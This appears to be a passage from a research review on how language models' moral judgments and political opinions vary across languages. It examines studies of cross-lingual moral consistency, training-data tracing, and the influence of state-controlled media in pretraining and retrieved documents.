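| All ten, average | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| All ten, range | 0.78–0.95 | 0.96–0.98 | 0.86–0.92 |
| Three among English, German and Chinese, average | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Seven with Arabic or Czech, average | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.89 |

At a correlation of 0.89, the scores in one language leave about 22% of the variation in another unexplained, more than three times the 6% left at 0.97.

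Pretraining on many languages together did not by itself raise average agreement, since the single-language models agreed just as well. But it may have had an effect in some languages. German and Chinese correlated with English at 0.95 and 0.94 in the multilingual model without explicit matching, but at 0.89 and 0.91 in the single-language models. Hämmerl and colleagues suggest that interference from English may explain the difference. They also found that each verb's score varied across the five languages by about the same amount in both kinds of model.

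The figure for the parallel-trained model depends somewhat on the test. *Do Multilingual Language Models Capture Differing Moral Norms?* (2022), an earlier paper by the same group, reported correlations of 0.92 to 0.98 for the same model, averaging 0.95. The later paper's average is about 0.02 higher. It doesn't explain the increase, but it mentions editing some questions to improve their translation. If that was the cause, the better wording had an effect a quarter as large as the gap between the two multilingual models.

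### Did parallel training remove cultural differences?

The parallel-trained model's languages agree largely because its training forces them to. Reimers and Gurevych (2020), in *Making Monolingual Sentence Embeddings Multilingual using Knowledge Distillation*, describe the method. An English model, M, acts as a teacher, and a multilingual student, M̂, learns to copy its embeddings by minimizing

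$$\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{j \in B}\left[\left(M(s_j)-\hat{M}(s_j)\right)^2+\left(M(s_j)-\hat{M}(t_j)\right)^2\right]$$

Here B is a batch of sentence pairs, sⱼ is an English sentence and tⱼ is its translation. The student's error is zero if it gives both sentences the teacher's embedding of the English one. A student with zero error would therefore give an Arabic question the same score as the English version, whatever Arabic writers thought about the subject.

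This intervention is much more direct than adding paired text to pretraining, which barely changed shared representations in Leino and Tiedemann's English–Finnish models. The high agreement therefore doesn't show that paired text would have the same effect in ordinary pretraining.

It's also unclear whether the differences that disappeared were cultural. The parallel-trained model's scores in different languages agreed with each other more than any model's scores agreed with the crowdworkers'. Hämmerl and colleagues take this as a sign of artificial similarity with English. But the single-language models show a similar pattern, although nobody had trained them to match translations. Their scores correlated at 0.90 with each other on average and at only 0.76 to 0.86 with the crowdworkers'.

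Parallel training may instead have corrected misunderstandings. About 90% of the total gap between the two multilingual models comes from the seven language pairs that include Arabic or Czech. XLM-R had been trained on less text in these two languages than in the other three. The parallel-trained model also matched the crowdworkers better in both Czech (0.85 versus 0.74) and Arabic (0.82 versus 0.77). In Chinese, however, it matched them less well (0.81 versus 0.86).

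The crowdworkers' answers can't show whether the model lost Czech, Arab or Chinese norms, because none of the crowdworkers came from the Czech Republic, an Arab country or China. They came from ten countries, mainly Brazil, India, the United Kingdom and the United States, and four were from Germany. A closer match with their answers could mean that the model understood the questions better or that it had moved towards foreign norms.

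Besides explicit matching, the two multilingual models also differ in their training sentences and training objectives. The model without explicit matching learned from machine-translated versions of one English dataset, which Hämmerl and colleagues call "implicitly parallel data". Training on such data may already have made that model's languages more alike, and may have made the single-language models more alike too. A cleaner experiment would tune XLM-R twice on the same translated sentences, with and without matching them, and a third time on native text.

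Hämmerl and colleagues acknowledge that the test questions were not chosen to reveal cultural differences. The questions range from greeting a friend to killing people, so the scores of two societies that agree about kindness and murder will correlate highly even if the societies disagree about much else. A few questions did divide people. On a scale from −1 to 1, volunteers at a German university gave eating meat an average of 0.0, while the crowdworkers gave it 0.8. For having a gun for self-defence, the averages were −0.7 and 0.0. Scores on such questions would be more informative than a correlation across the whole set.

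Another test also weakens the cultural interpretation. Hämmerl and colleagues gave their own models the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a survey of moral attitudes, and compared the results with human answers from China, the Czech Republic, Germany and the United States. The models' scores varied by language, but none matched the average pattern of human answers. Their scores for the statement "It is better to do good than to do bad" ranged from −0.55 to slightly positive. If the differences between languages didn't reflect human cultures before parallel training, removing them wasn't necessarily a cultural loss.

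### What the subtitles revealed

Hämmerl and colleagues also used English–German and English–Czech sentence pairs from film subtitles to look for the causes of disagreement. They scored both sentences in each pair with their own models, not the parallel-trained one, and examined the pairs whose scores differed most.

At first, the most extreme differences seemed to come from mistranslated or misaligned subtitles. In the English–German pairs, worse translations tended to have larger differences between the multilingual model's two scores, with a correlation of −0.28 between the difference and an automatic measure of translation quality. After Hämmerl and colleagues filtered out poor pairs, the correlation weakened to −0.10, though some weakening would be expected because filtering leaves less variation in quality. The original correlation accounts for only about 8% of the variation in score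 differences, so although bad pairs were prominent among the extreme cases, they explain little of the overall disagreement.

The researchers then read the 500 remaining pairs with the largest differences for each combination of models. Many differences came from misread words, as in these examples.

| Subtitle | English version | Multilingual model, original language | Multilingual model, English | Single-language model, original language |
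|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pures Gift.* (German) | Pure poison. | 0.65 | −0.69 | −0.61 |
| *Ich erwürg dich!* (German) | I'll strangle you! | 0.90 | −0.62 | −0.41 |
| *Jste vrah!* (Czech) | You're a murderer! | 0.38 | −0.77 | −0.97 |
| *Verräter wie Sie!* (German) | Traitors like you! | −0.39 | 0.72 | −0.56 |

The multilingual model probably confused German *Gift*, which means "poison", with the English word. Hämmerl and colleagues suggest that it may have confused Czech *vrah* ("murderer") with the Russian word for a doctor. It also apparently misread the English "like you" as a sign of affection. None of these differences suggests that Germans approve of poison or Czechs of murder. Training the model to match *Pures Gift* with "Pure poison" would probably correct that phrase's score without removing any German norm.

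These examples can't show how much of the disagreement comes from errors, because the researchers looked only at the largest differences. Real cultural differences might be smaller and spread across many sentences they didn't read.

The misaligned pairs in this analysis were test items, not training data, so they don't show how training on such pairs affects moral scores. Reimers and Gurevych did train on subtitles from the same source, which made up 21 million of their 25 million English–German pairs. If the parallel-trained model learned from similar data, its moral scores came to agree closely across languages despite some bad pairs, but nobody has compared it with a model trained only on clean pairs.

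Careful machine translation seems to be a smaller problem for moral tests than misalignment. Skórski (2026), in *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation*, used a Claude model to translate about 50,000 social media posts from English into Polish. Classifiers identified the posts' moral themes almost as well in Polish, with scores typically 0.01 to 0.02 lower on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Slang and culturally loaded expressions were the weak points. Hämmerl and colleagues used older translation systems, but their test questions were short and simple.

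### Later work with generative models

No later study appears to have repeated this comparison in a model that writes text. In *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) looked for directions in model activations that correspond to seven values, including fairness and truthfulness. They studied three families of generative models and 16 languages. For each value, they averaged the difference in activations between contrasting texts, such as a request for help making breakfast and one for help making a bomb, and compared the resulting directions across languages.

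In a 7-billion-parameter version of BLOOMZ, the four languages with the least training text had the directions least similar to those of other languages. This resembles the lower agreement for Arabic and Czech in XLM-R. In a version of Llama 2, whose training text was about 90% English, the directions for English differed from those for the other languages, which were similar to one another. The test sentences were machine-translated from English. Xu and colleagues did not compare models with and without parallel training.

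Similar directions don't guarantee similar answers. *Same Values, Different Languages?* (2026) found that directions for Chinese social values could influence a model's answers across languages, but the same dilemma still drew different responses depending on the language. Farid and colleagues likewise found that recent models' moral verdicts vary more across languages than their reasoning does.

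The closest later evidence on training comes from Han and colleagues, who tuned a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on English instructions and answers translated into six languages. In a second version, they also trained the model to produce similar activations for a text and its translations. Average accuracy on general knowledge rose by 0.9 points in the first version and 2.3 points in the second. Both versions became worse at questions whose answers depend on local culture, but the first lost less. This fits the concern that explicitly matching activations across languages can suppress local differences. However, the questions tested knowledge of customs, so applying the result to moral judgments is an inference.

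## Moral judgments of recent models in different languages

Researchers can directly compare chatbots' moral judgments across languages, which they could not do with the embedding models in that early test. But researchers who test finished chatbots rarely control the training text, so they can describe disagreement between languages much better than they can explain it.

Vida, Damken and Lauscher (2024), in *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences*, gave chatbots 6,500 dilemmas in ten languages about whom a self-driving car should spare. Aksoy (2024), in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, gave four models a questionnaire about moral values in eight languages. In both studies the answers varied with the language. The models are now old, but unusable answers are still more common in some languages than in others. In the study by Vida and colleagues, invalid or blocked answers spoiled 38% of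 the Arabic test sessions and 1% of the English ones.

### Fit with local judges

In the September 2026 version of their study, Farid and colleagues tested 13 open models with 2 billion to 70 billion parameters, including several from 2026. The models judged dilemmas in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The researchers used test sets translated from English and Chinese sources, as well as UniMoral, which has 194 dilemmas per language with judgments from native speakers of that language.

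The table shows how well the models matched those native judgments. The score is weighted F1, where 1 is a perfect match and random guessing between two verdicts gives about 0.5.

| Language | Average of 13 models | Lowest model | Highest model | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Spanish | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Chinese | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
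| Russian | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Arabic | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Hindi | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.70 |

These scores measure fit with local judges, not consistency, so a model could score well in every language and still contradict itself.

The low Hindi average probably doesn't reflect a difference in norms. Eleven of the 13 models scored 0.35 or less in Hindi, far below guessing. The formula suggests one way this could happen:

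$$\text{weighted F1} = \sum_{c} \frac{n_c}{n}\cdot\frac{2P_cR_c}{P_c+R_c}$$

Here n_c/n is the share of dilemmas for which the local judges chose verdict c. P_c is how often the model is right when it gives that verdict, and R_c is how often it gives that verdict when the judges did. A model that always gave the same verdict and was right 29% of the time would score 0.13. Unusable answers could also lower the score. In the one example that Farid and colleagues print in full, the Hindi answer contained no verdict that their program could read. Llama 3.3 70B scored between 0.67 and 0.76 in all six languages, so it is possible for a model to answer the Hindi dilemmas as local people do.

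Farid and colleagues stress that models do well in English even when the answer key comes from elsewhere. The native results support this, but the Chinese-origin test adds little evidence because the published scores on it average 0.52 in English, 0.51 in Russian and 0.46 in Chinese, all close to guessing.

Flip rates in an appendix measure consistency across languages. On the English-origin sets, English verdicts differed from Spanish ones in 18% of cases, from Russian ones in 20% and from Chinese ones in 21%. On the Chinese-origin set, Chinese and English verdicts differed in 18% of cases. About one verdict in five changed between these widely used languages, but without a same-language baseline, it's unclear how many would have changed after a simple rewording within the same language.

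The paper also reports flip rates of 9–13% for English, Spanish and Russian on the native set. These are hard to interpret, because the paper describes the native dilemmas as collected independently in each language, and a flip rate requires the same dilemma in both languages.

### Similar reasoning, different verdicts

One of the translated items asks whether an excuse is reasonable. The narrator usually exercises with a trainer but has stopped because the trainer is taking a break after overworking herself. In English and Chinese, a model accepted the excuse because the trainer needed rest, which was presumably the intended reasoning. In Arabic, the same model called the excuse unreasonable because the trainer could no longer train effectively. In Russian, it accepted the excuse for almost the same reason, that the break might indicate that the trainer was inefficient.

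Farid and colleagues argue that this is a general pattern, in which models reach different verdicts across languages but reason in a similar style. They had Llama 3.3 70B label the explanations of the best-performing model, Qwen3.5-27B, according to ten ethical theories. Utilitarianism, which judges acts by their consequences for everyone's welfare, led in five languages, with 38–56% of the total weight. In Hindi, deontology, the ethics of duties and rules, led with 38%. The explanations also went through similar stages in all six languages, such as identifying the problem and applying a principle. An expert who checked 40 explanations in English and Hindi largely agreed with the labels.

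The prompts may explain much of the convergence. Many specified which kind of ethics to apply, and the Hindi prompt for one test set described the model as an expert in utilitarian ethics. Explanations written under the same instruction should sound alike in any language. The analysis also covers only one model, whereas the figures for diverging verdicts come from all 13.

Another result is harder to attribute to the prompts. Farid and colleagues used a questionnaire to measure the moral values of the people who judged the native dilemmas, and checked whether those values predicted the models' choices. Concern about harm and care did not predict the choices in any of the six languages, and none of the values did in Arabic, Chinese or Hindi. With 194 dilemmas per language, the test could have missed modest links, but there is little evidence that the models' verdicts differ between languages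 because the models have absorbed each community's values.

### Tracing answers to training text

Most developers don't publish their training data, but the makers of OLMo 2 do. Farid and colleagues used OLMoTrace to look for the sources of the 32-billion-parameter version's answers. This tool searches an index of the training text for word sequences that also appear in an answer, and returns the documents containing them. The researchers traced about 26,000 English answers, 6,072 Chinese answers to the Chinese-origin dilemmas, and 970 answers to native dilemmas in the five languages other than English.

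Only about 3% of the words in the English answers were part of a verbatim match, and the overlap was similarly low in the other languages. Farid and colleagues conclude that the model generalizes from its training text instead of copying moral judgments. That is plausible, but the 3% is weak evidence for it, because they capped the density of matched passages at 0.05 when they ran the tool. The averages ranged from 0.018 in Hindi to 0.039 in Russian, so the cap may have hidden more extensive copying. They also point out that only about 1% of the matched words were in the part of the answer that states the decision, but that part is a single number and could hardly contain more.

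Most of the matched web pages were in the same language as the answer, including about 97% for English, 89% for Chinese and 85% for Spanish. The shares were also high for Arabic, Hindi and Russian. English, Chinese, Hindi and Russian answers mostly matched pages from the corresponding region. For Arabic and Spanish, the origin of many pages was unclear. A small share of the pages matched to non-English answers came from Western, English-speaking sources, most noticeably for Arabic, Chinese and Spanish.

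The ten most frequently matched pages for each language look different from the overall shares. Nine of the ten for Hindi are in English, many of them about India, and only one of the ten for Spanish is entirely in Spanish. These pages may be a small part of all the matches, so they don't necessarily contradict the overall shares. But one of the top pages for Arabic answers is in Chinese, so some matches must involve something other than Arabic prose, perhaps punctuation or the English labels that the answer format required.

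A match doesn't show that a page influenced the verdict. Thousands of pages contain the phrase "the greatest good for the greatest number", for example, and removing any one of them from the training text would probably not change an answer that uses it. The model may also have learned the judgment from pages that share no wording with its answer. Farid and colleagues say that their matches don't establish a cause. Establishing one would require retraining the model without the matched pages.

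A more basic limitation is that a Hindi sentence can only match text that contains Hindi, so the method can miss the influence of other languages. If a model learned from American advice columns that adult children should move out, and then gave that advice in Hindi, the tool would return Hindi pages with similar phrases and miss the columns. The method therefore almost guarantees that the answers and the sources it finds will be in the same language, so this match is little evidence of where the judgments came from.

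OLMo 2 is also unusual because its training text was mostly English. It scored 0.71 on the native English dilemmas but 0.17 in Arabic and 0.13 in Hindi. Matches for such poor answers may differ from those for a model that handles Hindi well. Farid and colleagues chose OLMo 2 because its data are open, and they don't present it as typical of multilingual models.

The tracing also doesn't separate translated pages from native ones. The page most often matched to Chinese answers is a Chinese article about executives' self-interest from an essay-help service aimed at students in New Zealand. It may have been written in Chinese or translated from an English essay, but it counts as a Chinese page either way. Researchers could at least estimate how much of the matched text is translated by checking whether the pages also exist in other languages, as Thompson and colleagues did for web text in general.

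### The language of the dilemma and the language of the reasoning

When someone describes a moral dilemma to a chatbot in Chinese, the model usually reasons about it in Chinese too. Li and colleagues varied the language of the dilemma and the language of the reasoning separately. They gave nine models, mostly from 2025, each dilemma in English and in Chinese, and told the models which of the two languages to reason in, making four combinations.

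The verdict on one dilemma depended on the language of the reasoning. In the dilemma, wealthy parents refuse financial support to their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. She is a recovering addict, and the couple have been dating for only six months.

| | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Dilemma in English | Against the parents | For the parents |
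| Dilemma in Chinese | Against the parents | For the parents |

To measure each effect across all dilemmas, Li and colleagues compared how often a model blamed the narrator. If Y(i, r) is the percentage of narrators it blames when the dilemma is in language i and the reasoning in language r, the two effects are

$$\Delta_{\text{reasoning}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|Y(E,C)-Y(E,E)| + |Y(C,C)-Y(C,E)|\big)$$

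$$\Delta_{\text{input}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|Y(C,E)-Y(E,E)| + |Y(C,C)-Y(E,C)|\big)$$

where E is English and C is Chinese. Baidu's Ernie 4.5 is the extreme case. On the Reddit dilemmas, it blamed 54.9% of narrators when everything was in English and 57.4% when only the dilemma was in Chinese. When it was told to reason in Chinese, it blamed 33.7% for English dilemmas and 30.9% for Chinese ones. Its reasoning effect was therefore about 24 points and its input effect less than 3.

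The shifts averaged 7.2 points for reasoning language and 3.5 for input language across the nine models. They were 6.9 and 3.3 on the dilemmas of Chinese origin.

The exact sizes are uncertain because the rates published for each model don't reproduce these averages. For the Reddit dilemmas, those rates give averages of 11.3 and 7.2 points. They also give an average reasoning effect of 19.4 points for xAI's Grok 4, but Li and colleagues report that changing the reasoning language flipped only 12.0% of its verdicts. A blame rate can't move by more than the share of verdicts that change, so some of the figures must be wrong unless these two cover different dilemmas. Reasoning language has the larger effect in both the reported averages and those calculated from the per-model rates.

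### Severity and flips

The difference largely disappears when one counts changed verdicts instead of comparing blame rates. On the Reddit dilemmas, changing the input language flipped an average of 18.3% of verdicts, and changing the reasoning language flipped 17.8%. On the Chinese-origin dilemmas, changing the input language flipped 16.1%, and changing the reasoning language flipped 13.1%.

The two results are compatible because flips can cancel out. Changing the input language made some verdicts harsher and others milder, with little overall effect. Changing the reasoning language shifted verdicts more in one direction. In 13,017 pairs of answers that differed only in reasoning language, 1,710 verdicts went from blaming the narrator to clearing them, and 808 went the other way. The net change is 6.9% of all pairs, close to the reported shift of 7.2 points. Reasoning language thus seems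 to affect how severe a model is overall, while both input and reasoning language affect which narrators it blames.

The two changes also tended to flip verdicts on the same dilemmas. Li and colleagues estimate that 33% of verdicts would have differed between the all-English and all-Chinese conditions if the effects had been independent, but only 22% did. Dilemmas whose verdicts flip under either change may simply be close calls, and rewording them in English might flip the verdicts too.

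### Translation, instructions and length

Translation errors can't explain the effect of reasoning language when the dilemma stays in English, because the model reads the same story both times, but they could explain part of the effect of input language. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on the Reddit dilemmas with Google Translate and eight of the models, and found average shifts of 7.8 points for reasoning language and 3.4 for input language.

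This makes it unlikely that one translator's quirks produced the pattern, but the average depends heavily on a few models. In the repeat, the reasoning effect was 27.9 points for Ernie, 10.4 for DeepSeek R1 and 7.7 for NVIDIA's Nemotron. For four of the other five models, the two effects were about equal, and for Claude Sonnet 4 the input effect was slightly larger. Without Ernie, the average reasoning effect is 4.9 points and the average input effect is 2.9.

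The instruction may also have changed something other than the reasoning language. It cast the model as a native speaker, and a model could take on that role without changing language. When Ernie got Chinese-origin dilemmas in Chinese with an instruction to reason in English, it never complied, but it blamed 43.6% of narrators, compared with 31.5% when told to reason in Chinese. It reasoned in Chinese both times, so the 12-point difference must come from something else, such as the role or the language of its final explanation. The reasoning effect was smaller among the six models that usually complied, but at 5.2 points it still exceeded the 3.5-point effect of input language.

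Li and colleagues tried to separate the role from the language by telling three models to answer in Chinese but apply the moral standards they would use in English. This reduced flips by 12% to 33%, but the test had only 30 stories, and those percentages correspond to four fewer flips for Ernie and one fewer each for Qwen and Claude.

The length of the models' reasoning is another possible explanation, since shorter reasoning tended to go with milder verdicts. Their Chinese reasoning had about a quarter as many characters as their English reasoning. Chinese needs fewer characters to express the same content, but the models may also have reasoned less in Chinese.

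The experiment still suggests that some of the inconsistency must arise after the model has read the dilemma. If the model only understood the two versions of a story differently, changing the reasoning language would not have affected its judgments of the same English text. Better matching of English and Chinese sentences would not necessarily remove this part of the inconsistency, which could come from the tone of Chinese text in pretraining, the examples of reasoning used in post-training or the role in the prompt.

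### Judging other people's answers

Chen and colleagues released a different kind of test in February 2026 and have since added newer models. Models read a question and an answer about a public issue, such as migration or religious freedom, and decide whether the answer expresses appropriate values. The test has 4,750 pairs in 14 languages, and native speakers set the correct labels using shared criteria. The table shows the lowest and highest accuracy for six models, with only a definition of appropriate values in the prompt and with a detailed checklist.

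| Model | Definition only | Range | With checklist | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Chinese 57%, Spanish 83% | 26 points | Urdu 64%, Chinese 79% | 15 points |
| GPT-5.4 | Chinese 66%, French 83% | 18 points | Urdu 70%, Indonesian 83% | 13 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | German 61%, Japanese 77% | 16 points | Vietnamese 76%, Thai 87% | 11 points |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | English 63%, Thai 77% | 13 points | English 73%, Thai 91% | 18 points |
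| Claude Opus 4.6 | German 69%, Japanese 81% | 12 points | Urdu 75%, French 85% | 11 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | English 66%, Spanish 75% | 9 points | Korean 74%, French 87% | 13 points |

The smaller ranges may be mostly due to chance, because each language has only 250 to 350 question-answer pairs. Sampling error alone would typically produce a range of around 8 points for a model that was equally accurate in all 14 languages, at about 70%. Kimi's 9-point range is therefore no evidence of a real difference between languages. GPT-5.2's 26-point range is far too large to be chance.

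Even a large gap between languages may depend on the prompt. GPT-5.2 did best in Spanish and worst in Chinese when given the definition, but with the checklist it did best in Chinese and second-worst in Spanish. A poor grasp of Chinese is therefore unlikely to explain its low score with the definition. That prompt may have left GPT-5.2 to apply its own standard, which apparently matched the Spanish labels better than the Chinese ones.

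Without the checklist, Qwen and Kimi did worst in English, whereas English led in Farid and colleagues' results. But Chen and colleagues collected the questions separately in each language, so the English set may be harder. Because the questions differ, their test also measures agreement with native annotators, not whether a model would judge the same answer the same way in two languages.

### How the four mechanisms fare

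None of these studies measured how much translated text the models were trained on, so they can only show whether the models behave as each mechanism predicts.

If translated text carries the source culture's norms into other languages, verdicts should agree across languages and match local opinion less well outside that culture. Farid and colleagues' results partly fit this prediction, since verdicts matched each language's own judges most closely in English and the same style of reasoning dominated in most languages. But a model could also learn English-language norms directly from English text and apply them in Hindi without training on any translations. And roughly one verdict in five changed between English and Spanish, Russian or Chinese, so any imported norms don't produce uniform answers.

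Shared representations should make the input language matter less, but it evidently still matters. Changing it flipped 16–18% of verdicts in Li and colleagues' experiment, although differences in wording between the translations probably account for some of those flips. A model could also represent both versions of a story identically and still judge more mildly when told to reason in Chinese.

A poor grasp of the language would explain why Arabic and Hindi had the lowest scores on the native dilemmas, and why changing the input language moved verdicts in both directions. It doesn't explain why verdicts tended to become milder with Chinese reasoning, since misunderstandings should move verdicts in no consistent direction. The scores of individual models are also hard to explain this way. Qwen3.5's match with Arabic judges rose from 0.35 in its smallest version to 0.90 in its largest, but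 in Hindi both versions scored 0.34. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model than the largest Qwen, scored 0.79 in Hindi. Trouble with the answer format could produce this pattern more easily than a poor grasp of the language could.

The crowding-out hypothesis assumes that native text carries something that translations lack. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* offers tentative evidence of this. Ratings varied more across languages than they did for the control stories when a story only hinted at an institution's failure, but not when it named the failing institution. Models were stricter about some of the acts in these stories when prompted in Danish and Japanese than in Hindi and Bengali, which would make sense if the text in each language reflected how far its speakers can rely on their institutions.

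However, the main planned comparison, between hinted and explicit versions, was not statistically significant (p = 0.086). Differences in ratings were also not significantly related to differences in the quality of institutions across the nine languages. The predicted link appeared only after the researcher excluded Chinese, which was not planned in advance. If the effect is real, replacing native Hindi pages with translated English ones could make the Hindi ratings more consistent with the Danish ones by removing local experience of India from the training text.

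## Political opinions and state media published in many languages

Some governments publish news in many languages to persuade people. If Russian state outlets report in English, Spanish and Arabic that Crimea "rejoined" Russia, a model trained on all three versions may repeat that account in all three languages, making its answers consistent but slanted. But if a model learns about Crimea from Russia's domestic media in Russian and from Ukraine's in Ukrainian, it may give a different account in each language.

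The first effect resembles the import of norms through translation, except that the publisher intends it. The second requires no translated text at all.

### State media in web text

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) measured how much state media is in FineWeb and FineWeb2, two collections of filtered web pages for pretraining. Its dataset, WorldStateMedia, contains 118 million articles from 136 countries in 114 languages.

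They took their labels from State Media Monitor, a database that sorts outlets by funding, ownership and editorial control into seven levels of state control. They merged the seven levels into two, controlled and independent. "State media" therefore covers both the BBC, which counts as independent, and Russia's RT, which counts as controlled. The last column of the table is the product of the two columns before it.

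| Language | Web pages from state media | Share of those from controlled outlets | All web pages from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
| Hausa | 7.0% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% | 4.4% |

State media makes up only 1.0% of pages in Russian and 0.2% in Chinese, because those languages have so much other text. The "controlled" label doesn't show which government is in control. It covers Voice of America and Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty (State Media Monitor reclassified their parent agency in 2025), so a controlled outlet that publishes in Belarusian may not support the Belarusian government.

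In English, the share of state media pages that came from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, mainly because pages from independent outlets nearly disappeared. Independent outlets fell from about 0.22% to 0.01% of all English pages over this period, while controlled outlets rose from about 0.14% to 0.18%. State media as a whole fell from 0.36% to 0.19%. Controlled pages more than doubled around 2016, but the jump in their share of state media after mid-2024 came mostly from independent publishers blocking web crawlers. Li, Haider and colleagues applied the 2025 labels to every year, but the rise is similar with the 2022 labels, from 33% to 82%.

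They also compared 269,001 articles from state-controlled outlets in Russia and Ukraine. In English, 215,984 articles came from Russian outlets and only 4,066 from Ukrainian ones, and the Russian outlets supplied 95–99% of the factual statements on most topics related to Crimea. The gap was smaller in the countries' own languages, with 31,000 articles in Russian and 17,951 in Ukrainian. State media could therefore push a model towards the Russian account in English and towards different accounts in Russian and Ukrainian. But models also learn about Crimea from a great deal of other English text.

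### Training on scripted news

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such text by training on it. They studied China, where the Communist Party's Publicity Department writes articles for newspapers to print. Their "state-coordinated media" consists of 530,694 of these scripted articles and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

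They first looked for long stretches of the same wording in CulturaX, an open collection of training text. About 3.1 million Chinese documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. These figures are much higher than the 0.2% in WorldStateMedia, partly because WorldStateMedia counts only pages on the outlets' own websites. In CulturaX, just 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, and the rest came from other sites that contained the same wording.

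For the training experiment, Waight and colleagues used the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which had been trained on very little Chinese. They continued its pretraining on one of three kinds of Chinese text: scripted news, other news from state-controlled newspapers, or general web pages with no sign of state-coordinated wording. They trained each version on up to 64,000 passages of at most 512 tokens. All versions then received the same post-training, mostly in English, and answered 144 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o compared each answer with that of a model without the extra pretraining and chose the one more favourable to China. If the extra pretraining made no difference, each model's answers would be chosen 50% of the time.

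After training on only 6,400 passages of scripted news (at most 3.3 million tokens), the model gave the more favourable answer to almost 80% of the questions in Chinese. The other two kinds of text had a smaller effect in the same direction, so part of the effect comes from Chinese text in general. Differences in subject may also have contributed, because the scripted articles matched the other news only in broad topic, year and length.

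The answers to "Is China an autocracy?" show how large the change could be. The original model and the one trained on general web pages both said yes. The model trained on other state-controlled news said no and called China's system a hybrid. The model trained on scripted news answered that "China is a democratic country".

The effect was strongest for questions in simplified Chinese, the script of the training text, followed by traditional Chinese, Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean. These languages share progressively fewer tokens with simplified Chinese. Answers in Russian, Spanish and Vietnamese changed less. English answers also became more favourable, though less than Chinese ones. Text in one language can therefore shift a model's opinions in several languages and make those opinions less consistent across languages. The loss of consistency is an inference, because Waight and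 colleagues compared each model only with the original in the same language.

The result held in a smaller, newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers also had GPT-4o translate the post-training examples into Chinese, which weakened the effect on Chinese answers. Machine-translated post-training may offset some of what a model learned from native text, although the experiment doesn't show why.

Commercial models may respond less strongly to scripted news. In this experiment, the news came at the end of pretraining, and models tend to retain recent material better. Llama 2 also had little other Chinese text to counterbalance it. Because the news was all in Chinese, the experiment tested only the effect of domestic media. Testing the effect of a government that publishes the same message in many languages would require training on the same articles in several languages.

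### The same question in two languages

If commercial models have learned from state-coordinated media, they should be more favourable to China in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages and translated the answers, so that nine research assistants could compare each pair without knowing the original languages. On questions about China, the assistants judged the answer originally in Chinese more favourable 75.3% of the time. On other questions, they did so 52.8% of the time, about what chance would produce.

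The assistants had to choose one answer from each pair, so a slight difference in tone counted as much as a complete reversal, and the result doesn't show how often answers reversed. With GPT-4o or Claude Opus as the judge, the larger models showed the pattern more often than the smaller ones (84.0% for GPT-4o against 72.6% for GPT-3.5, and 88.2% for Claude Opus against 68.8% for Claude Sonnet). Better models evidently don't become more consistent on every kind of question.

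The researchers then asked four models about 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. Where the press was less free, answers in the local language tended to be more favourable to the government than answers in English. Where the press was freest, answers in the local language differed little from those in English or were slightly less favourable. The pattern did not appear when the researchers asked about the United States or China in the same languages, so a more positive tone in some languages doesn't fully explain it. Good Authority, a politics website, reports the same pattern for OpenAI's more recent GPT-5.5 in 38 countries.

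These comparisons can't show that state media is the cause. People in countries with less press freedom may write more favourably about their governments out of fear or conviction, without copying any state outlet. Censorship also removes criticism from the web, which could have the same effect as adding praise. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that none of their studies is decisive on its own, but argue that state control of the media best explains the combined results.

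A model's answers also depend on its developer. The researchers found that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to China than GPT-4o's on 99% of questions. Both models were presumably trained on a lot of Chinese web text, so the gap may come from differences in post-training or in how the developers chose their data.

### Territorial disputes and retrieved documents

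Many chatbots search for documents before they answer, so state media can also influence an answer even if it wasn't in the training text. Li, Haider and colleagues tested this with BorderLines, a set of 720 questions about 251 disputed territories. The questions ask which country a territory belongs to, in English and in the languages of the countries that claim it. Four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, answered the questions with no documents, with Wikipedia articles or with state media articles.

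The researchers varied which articles the models received. In one condition, the language of the question determined which country's media the articles came from. For a question about Crimea, the model received articles from Russian outlets if the question was in Russian and from Ukrainian outlets if it was in Ukrainian. In the other condition, the articles came from a pool that included media from all the countries claiming the territory. The researchers also compared articles in English, which are mainly for foreign readers, with articles in other languages, which are mainly for domestic readers.

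Answers differed most across languages when each question came with articles from only one country, all in English. In that setup, Llama and Command-R, another open model, agreed with Wikipedia more than twice as often when answering in the language of the country that controls a territory as when answering in the other claimants' languages. English articles may be more one-sided because they address foreigners, or English text may sway the models more easily, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

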